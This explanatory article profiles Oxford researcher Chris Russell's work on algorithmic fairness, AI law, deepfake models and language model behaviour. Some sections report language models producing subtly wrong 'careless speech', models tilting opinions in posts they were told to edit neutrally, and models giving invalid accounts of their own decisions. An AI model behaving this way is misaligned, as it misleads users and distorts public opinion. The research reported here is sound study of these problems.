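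An average gap near zero can hide large gaps in individual departments, partly because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. One of the six Berkeley departments admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. Wachter and colleagues attributed such fluctuations to chance, but with 933 applicants, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The departmental figures are therefore worth reading alongside the average.

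Wachter and colleagues credited the measure to a 2013 paper by Faisal Kamiran and two co-authors, and noted that statisticians had used the same approach for more than 45 years. They proposed that courts adopt it as standard evidence and consider the size of a disparity instead of a pass-or-fail result. In a system that judges millions of people, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

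### Who chooses the variable?

One objection is that the result depends on what one conditions on. The disparity in the example is 0.36 for the university as a whole and 0 after conditioning on department. If the university had steered women towards department B, or had given B fewer places because mostly women applied, conditioning on department would hide real discrimination. A pay audit that compares only people in the same job grade has the same weakness if the employer promotes men faster.

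Wachter and colleagues replied that a court must decide which factors are reasonable to condition on, just as it decides how much disparity is too much. They said that CDD cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal or justified. They also warned against searching every possible subgroup, since some will show a gap by chance. A subgroup should be tested alone only if there was good reason to suspect bias before anyone saw the figures.

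This answer works well in a trial. It is less useful when a developer runs the calculation privately, before any judge is involved, and can try several variables and report the one that gives the most flattering result. The calculation also requires data on race, sex or religion, which many organisations avoid collecting. The paper acknowledged that asking for such data was not "a neutral request".

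In a second paper, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) argued that EU law aims to dismantle existing inequality as well as to avoid adding to it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems* (2021), they classed 13 of 20 fairness measures as "bias preserving" because these measures take the status quo as given.

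Comparing error rates, for example, can miss a disparity that a classifier copies from past decisions. Suppose a firm used to hire 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. A classifier that copies those decisions perfectly makes no errors for either sex, so its error rates are equal. But women make up 64% of those rejected and 33% of those hired, a disparity of 0.30 that remains after conditioning on qualifications.

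Russell and his co-authors preferred "bias transforming" measures, which require developers to decide openly which inequalities they can justify, and they considered CDD the one most compatible with the Court's idea of equality. That seems right only if the conditioning variable is free of the inequality. Conditioning on job grade in a firm that promotes men faster would also preserve the bias. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), by a different group of researchers, makes the related point that computer scientists and judges often leave their value judgements implicit.

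### From the paper to the product

In December 2020, Amazon launched SageMaker Clarify, which checks machine-learning models and their data for bias and estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It is part of SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building and running such models. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist who advised the team, said in Amazon Science's *How Clarify helps machine learning developers detect unintended bias* that developers previously had to write their own checks or rely on open-source code of uneven quality.

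Amazon tells the story of CDD in an Amazon Science article, *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on Clarify, found the Oxford paper while reviewing the literature. He called it "beautifully written" and said CDD was his favourite metric in the product. The article is Amazon's own publicity, and it does not report how many customers use CDD or whether it has changed any decisions. It also calls CDD a new test, which the Oxford paper does not.

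Russell almost certainly joined Amazon after Clarify adopted the measure. The Oxford Internet Institute reported the adoption on 19 December 2020 in *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software*. A fuller version under the same title, which the institute dates to April 2021, still describes him as a group leader at the Turing. It is probably the December text reposted, because the institute's release of 8 March 2021 already places him at Amazon. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on the product, does not list him among its 21 authors. So the adoption seems to have come from Das's reading, not from an author promoting his work inside the company.

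Amazon Science lists him as a senior applied scientist. He appears to have been based in Tübingen, Germany, according to the affiliations on the 2021 sea-ice paper by Andersson and colleagues. He also remained a coordinator of the Oxford Internet Institute's research programme on the governance of emerging technologies. Little is public about his duties on Amazon's products, but his papers from these years cover both of his fields, including work on turning images into maps and on testing whether fairness methods work as claimed.

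### Fairness by making everyone worse off

*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), by Dominik Zietlow, Russell and colleagues, found that many of the standard fairness methods for image classification narrowed the gap between groups while also lowering accuracy for the most disadvantaged group. Fairness in machine learning is usually presented as giving up some overall accuracy to do better for the group the system served worst.

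The explanation is how much a model can learn. A small model cannot fit every group well at once, so improving its fit for one group worsens its fit for another, and a fairness rule can shift that balance. A large neural network can fit nearly all of its training examples, from every group. It is unfair only on new images, where it does worse on groups it has not learned to generalise to.

Suppose a network classifies every training photograph correctly but gets 95% of new photographs right for one group and 85% for another. There is no gap in the training data for a fairness rule to correct. Applied to new data, the rule can easily equalise the groups by adding errors to the first, but it provides no new information that would improve accuracy for the second.

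The researchers proposed an adaptive form of data augmentation, which adds altered or artificial examples to the training set. It was the only method they tested that improved results for the disadvantaged groups. The finding applies to high-capacity image networks and does not show that the older methods fail in the smaller models they were designed for.

### Does a fair network guess your sex?

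A second Amazon study looked at how neural networks achieve equal acceptance rates. In *Are two heads the same as one?* (2022), Michael Lohaus, Russell and colleagues built a network with two "heads", the final parts that turn a network's internal features into predictions. One head performed the original task and the other predicted the person's protected attribute. After training, the researchers merged the two into a single head. In simplified form, the merged score is

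$$h(x)=f(x)+\lambda\,g(x)$$

where $f$ is the score for the task, $g$ is the prediction of the attribute, and $\lambda$ is set so that both groups have the same acceptance rate. Suppose two applicants each score 0.48 and the pass mark is 0.50. If $g$ is 1 for a person the network takes to be a woman and −1 for a person it takes to be a man, then with $\lambda=0.05$ the woman scores 0.53 and passes, while the man scores 0.43 and fails.

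A network built this way plainly uses sex. The researchers found that its decisions closely matched those of networks trained by existing fairness methods, which have no visible second head. They could also reverse the process, combining an ordinary fair network with a head that predicts the attribute to recover the unfair, most accurate classifier. The existing methods therefore seem to do much the same thing internally.

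That matters in the United States, where treating individuals differently because of a protected attribute counts as "disparate treatment". Lohaus, Russell and colleagues argued that these methods, including their own, are likely to be unlawful there in a wide range of situations. This is a legal argument in a computer science paper, not a court ruling, but it suggests that the usual technical fix for unequal outcomes may create a new legal problem for companies.

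Russell combined the two studies in a February 2023 talk in Lausanne called "The limitations of algorithmic fairness". According to EPFL's *Talk of Chris Russell (AWS)* (2023), he also planned to discuss how the behaviour of fair machine learning is "often undesirable" and what the alternatives might be.

### The case against levelling down

Russell, Mittelstadt and Wachter made the fuller argument in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that the field levels down by default, meaning that it makes groups equal by worsening results for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. If researchers measure fairness only as a gap between groups, any change that closes the gap counts as success, including one that harms everybody.

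In medical screening, for example, a system might look for cancer in two groups, each with 100 patients who have the disease.

| System | Cancers found, group 1 | Cancers found, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Levelled down | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Worse for both | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| At least 85 in each group | 90 | 85 | 5 |

The second system misses 20 more cancers than the original and finds no additional ones, and the third misses 30 more. The fourth finds 15 more, all in the group that the original served worse. Yet the second and third systems count as perfectly fair, and the fourth does not, if fairness is measured only by the gap.

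Philosophers have argued for decades about whether equality is worth anything when it benefits no one. Some egalitarians hold that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, because it is more equal, even if it is worse overall. Lowering one group's success can also help another when they compete for something scarce, such as jobs. Neither argument gives much support to levelling down in the screening system, where missing a tumour in one group helps nobody in the other. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticised researchers in the field for not doing the measurement and reporting needed to justify levelling down, but did not claim that it is always wrong.

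The criticism also applies to CDD if a company treats it as a target. A lender that refuses women more often than men could bring its CDD to zero by refusing more men. Wachter and colleagues had proposed the measure as evidence for courts, but a developer using Clarify can also treat it as a target.

The 2023 paper proposes looking at the harm each group suffers rather than at the gaps between groups. One way is to set a minimum standard for every group, as in the last row of the table. This has drawbacks too. If the system finds more cancers in group 2 by flagging more doubtful scans, more healthy people in that group will have unnecessary tests. Someone also has to decide whether the minimum should be 85 or 95, and the 2020 paper had reserved that kind of choice for judges and regulators.

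## What has he worked on at Oxford since 2023, and what does he say about AI's risks?

Russell's post is part of a research programme on AI, Government and Policy, which the Dieter Schwarz Foundation also funds. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the programme supports staff and doctoral students who study the effects of AI, as well as a partnership with the Technical University of Munich's campus in Heilbronn. Russell is also a founding member of the institute's Governance of Emerging Technologies programme, which looks for legal, ethical and technical remedies for problems that new technology causes.

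He appears to still hold the post. Exeter College lists him under the same title, and a May 2026 paper he co-wrote on AI and public opinion gives the Oxford Internet Institute as his affiliation. His profile there also mentions a project to detect inflammatory arthritis early with machine learning. Four doctoral students listed on the profile have co-written recent papers with him on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

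### A separate threshold for each group

At Amazon, Russell wrote a prototype of a program for making classifiers fairer. The finished version is open source, and *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) describes how it works.

Many classifiers give each person a score and say yes if the score reaches a threshold. OxonFair leaves the trained classifier as it is and chooses a threshold for each group. The decision is yes if

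$$f(x)-t\cdot G(x)\ge 0$$

where $f(x)$ is the person's score, $t$ is the list of thresholds and $G(x)$ picks out the one for that person's group.

Suppose a hospital wants to find at least 80% of the ill patients in each of two groups. The five ill patients in the first group score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five in the second score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6 for both groups, the hospital finds four in the first group but only one in the second. If it lowers the second group's threshold to 0.35, it finds four there too, but it also gets more false alarms among that group's healthy patients.

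The user chooses a measure to maximise, such as accuracy, and a condition, such as the 80% minimum. OxonFair then tries combinations of thresholds and keeps the best one that meets the condition. It sorts each group by score and keeps running totals of right and wrong decisions, so it doesn't have to recount everyone for each combination. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. In one test with two groups, the search took 0.04 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Fairlearn, a popular toolkit from Microsoft. With five groups, OxonFair took 43 seconds and Fairlearn took 47.

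OxonFair can choose the thresholds on held-out data, which the classifier did not see in training. This addresses a problem from Russell's work on levelling down, where a network that fitted its training data perfectly showed no gap to correct. Delaney and colleagues reproduced the problem with a simple decision tree that predicted people's incomes. On the training data, Fairlearn's version was 100% accurate and had no gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases it found. On new data, both versions were 81% accurate, but the gap was 8.8 percentage points with Fairlearn and 1.1 with OxonFair.

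OxonFair also works on images, which Fairlearn does not support. For a set of inconsistently labelled attributes in photographs of celebrities, it cut the gap between men and women from 21.9 points to 2.4, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.1%. It did less well on text, apparently because the datasets contained few positive examples. On one set of Twitter posts, reducing the gap from 21.4 points to 2.1 lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 84.7%.

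Delaney and colleagues say that the method is "a form of positive discrimination" and may be inappropriate in many settings for legal or ethical reasons. It can enforce the minimum standards that Russell argued for in 2023, but it can still lead to levelling down if a user asks only for a smaller gap. It also does not support counterfactual fairness, his 2017 definition, because it uses counts of right and wrong decisions in each group and has no causal model of individuals.

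### Should language models have to tell the truth?

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell described a kind of error they called careless speech. This is text that a reader would reasonably take as factual but that contains small mistakes, leaves out context, relies on one school of thought or gives no sign of uncertainty. They considered it a greater risk than obvious inventions because often only an expert would notice the problem. It misinforms individual readers, and over time it may narrow what a society knows, as models repeat majority views and later models train on their output.

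Wachter and colleagues disputed the claim that better data will solve the problem. A language model predicts likely text, they argued, so it tends to be right where the right answer is common in its training data. Human feedback can improve accuracy, but raters also tend to prefer answers that sound assertive. The paper's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current models err. Less dated is its argument about incentives, which is that companies want products people find helpful and truth is only one of several design goals.

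European law offered little help. Existing duties to tell the truth mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but this disclosure does not make its answers more accurate. Liability rules usually require a specific harm to a specific person, and careless speech rarely causes one.

The most promising precedent in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed in the name of a food-supplement company's chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology", though he had no connection with either. The suggestions reflected other users' searches, but the Federal Court of Justice held that people expect them to have some real connection with the name, and so found that Google had infringed the chairman's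 rights. The precedent is narrow, since Google had to act only once it knew of the problem, and the suggestions had damaged a man's reputation, which most careless speech doesn't do.

Wachter and colleagues proposed a new duty for companies that provide language models. Providers would have to use diverse sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public in decisions on contentious subjects.

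Under the paper's proposal, the duty would govern how a provider checks and justifies its model's claims. No single body would decide what is true, which matters because neither a government nor a company seems a safe choice for that role. This helps with disputed questions in history or philosophy. It works less well where the evidence clearly favours one side, because a court would still have to decide whether including a second view was careful or misleading. The paper also considers the burden on business, and argues that the law already restricts economic freedom to protect public goods such as health and the environment.

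### Small edits and public opinion

Tsirtsis, Rawal, Russell, Mittelstadt and Wachter later measured one subtle distortion that arises when people let AI polish their social media posts, in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026).

The researchers had nine language models edit human-written texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the meaning. Other programs then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The edits shifted the opinions in the texts in consistent directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinions correlated only moderately with its edits (0.41). When asked directly about atheism, the models gave favourable answers, but they tended to edit posts against it.

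To estimate the effect on a whole network, the researchers adapted a standard model of how opinions spread:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly they hold to their original view. $W_{ij}$ is person $j$'s influence on person $i$, and $f$ is the change the AI makes to an opinion before others see it. In the simplest version, $f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$, which moves every opinion partway towards a fixed point $\nu$.

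Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with $\nu=1$, $m=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.2$. One edit turns 0.5 into 0.55. People who read the edited posts move to 0.54, and the AI then edits their new posts to 0.586. As this repeats, opinions settle at about 0.64, nearly three times as far from the start as a single edit would take them.

The edits were measured, but the drift in public opinion is a prediction from equations and simulations on real social networks. Nobody has shown it in actual users, who might rewrite a suggestion or discount posts that look machine-made.

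Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the model Grok to add context. Following X's published code, they asked Grok to explain posts about abortion. The context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions to Grok. A platform can therefore bias such a feature, deliberately or not, without retraining the model. They concluded that existing EU law may not be enough to deal with this.

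### Counting deepfake generators

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for downloadable AI models that produce images of real, identifiable people. Developers make most of these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to adapt an existing image generator with little computation. LoRA leaves the generator's original numbers unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For example, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers has a million entries, but two tables of 1,000 by 8 can represent a useful change to it with only 16,000. Online guides said that about 20 pictures of a person, 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card were enough to make a model of that person.

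Users of Civitai, a website for sharing such models, label their uploads. The researchers collected all 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity", which had almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers looked more closely at 15,349 variants of two popular image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They classified about 2,080 as deepfake generators based on their names and descriptions, and 96% of these depicted women. Deepfake generators made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the variants of Flux, which had appeared only in August 2024.

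The figure of nearly 35,000 covers models of identifiable people, whatever their purpose. It is harder to say how many were meant for sexual images. The researchers generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, and relied on labels and descriptions. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were labelled "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit label such as "nude". Sexual intent may well have been more common than the labels suggest, since Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people and uploaders had reason to hide it. But a news summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's site described the models as "intended for" non-consensual sexualised images, which is a stronger claim than the count supports.

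Civitai's rules at the time covered sample pictures more clearly than the models themselves, so an uploader could post a model with innocent samples. Hawkins and colleagues wanted hosting sites to require evidence of consent, and wanted regulators to be able to act against people who create or use these models as well as those who share the images. During the study, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes its own image generators.

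### Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The 2017 method of counterfactual explanation searches for the smallest change to an input that would alter a classifier's decision. With a chatbot, a user can instead ask it what change would alter its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answers are correct.

The researchers used three tasks small enough to check completely. In one, a model had to predict whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers asked for a prediction on all 1,600 possible houses, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They then asked the model for such a change and submitted the altered house in a new conversation. They counted the explanation as valid if the prediction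 reversed.

The researchers measured the size of a change with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and takes the average:

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\mathrm{range}_k}$$

With four features and between one and five bedrooms, adding a bedroom is a change of $\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{4}=0.0625$.

When simply asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the seven models usually gave one that worked but was much too large. The changes from OpenAI's o3 always worked, but on the house task they exceeded the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different houses. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 gave the largest house available in 46% of cases. Such answers are true but useless, because they don't show how small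 a change would have been enough.

When asked for the smallest change, the models instead often made changes too small to alter the prediction. On a task about predicting incomes, the share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36% on average. Across all models and tasks, only 15% of answers gave the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

Poor arithmetic does not explain this, at least for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four houses every time. The predictions were also stable enough to explain. When the researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording. In 30 reasoning traces, a version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own decision. Telling it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

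All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and the tasks had at most four features, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Either way, it is sensible for anyone who gets such an explanation to give the model the altered case in a new conversation, which will at least show whether the claim is true.

A model's internal activity may be more informative than what it says about itself. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would solve a problem before it started writing. They recorded the numbers inside the network just after it had read the question and trained a probe, a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to make the prediction. For one small mathematics model, the probe ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, compared with 64% for a method that used only the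 words of the question and 50% for guessing.

This makes it possible to send easy questions to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. On a standard set of mathematics problems, such a system matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. But the probe became less reliable as models reasoned for longer. More reasoning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe scored 0.76, so the information seems to remain in the network in a form that is harder to read.

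### Testing agents for government work

Russell's 2026 work closest to his job title is on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a public body can use existing benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, to judge if an agent is fit to use.

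They concluded from research on public administration that a useful benchmark should have realistic tasks specific to the public sector. The tasks should depend on one another, as they do in an office, where an error on a form can spoil every later step of a benefit claim. The benchmark should report cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

The researchers collected more than 1,300 papers and had a language model label them against these criteria. No benchmark met all of them. About 21% of papers reported cost, 2% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with a public-sector subject.

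To check the language model's labels, people labelled 54 of the papers themselves. The two sets of labels often differed on whether tasks were properly linked, but matched well on cost and fairness. Rystrøm and colleagues argued that the model was generally more generous than the people, which would make "none" a safe conclusion. But the model marked only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, while people marked 24%, so it may have missed some. The conclusion still looks sound, mainly because so few papers measured fairness.

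### His own views on AI's risks

Most of these opinions are jointly authored, and Russell has said much less on his own. When he was appointed in 2023, he called the institute "the place to be researching responsible and ethical AI". He announced a critical view of fair machine learning in his Lausanne talk that year. He didn't rank AI's dangers or set out a policy for dealing with them in either case.

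His co-authors have often been the ones to speak in public. In the University of Oxford's press release on careless speech (2024), Wachter says that current incentives favour profit and lower liability over truth. When the deepfake study came out, the *Oxford Mail* reported that its lead author, Hawkins, had called for more controls.

According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Policy engagement* page, Russell has influenced ethical frameworks and tools in public institutions, including the NHS Clinical AI Fellowship, a training scheme in Britain's health service. The page does not describe what changed as a result.

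Two of the joint papers touch on larger dangers. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agents in government could in the long term shift power from human decision makers to "unsteerable, opaque systems". Wachter and colleagues criticise AI companies and the media for promoting language models in terms that suggest human-like intelligence while also warning of "existential risks". They argue that such talk encourages people to trust the models' answers, but they do not assess whether the warnings are right. The institute itself wrote the programme page's reference to "future existential threats".

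None of this shows what Chris Russell thinks about catastrophe or the loss of human control over AI. He is not Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about those risks.
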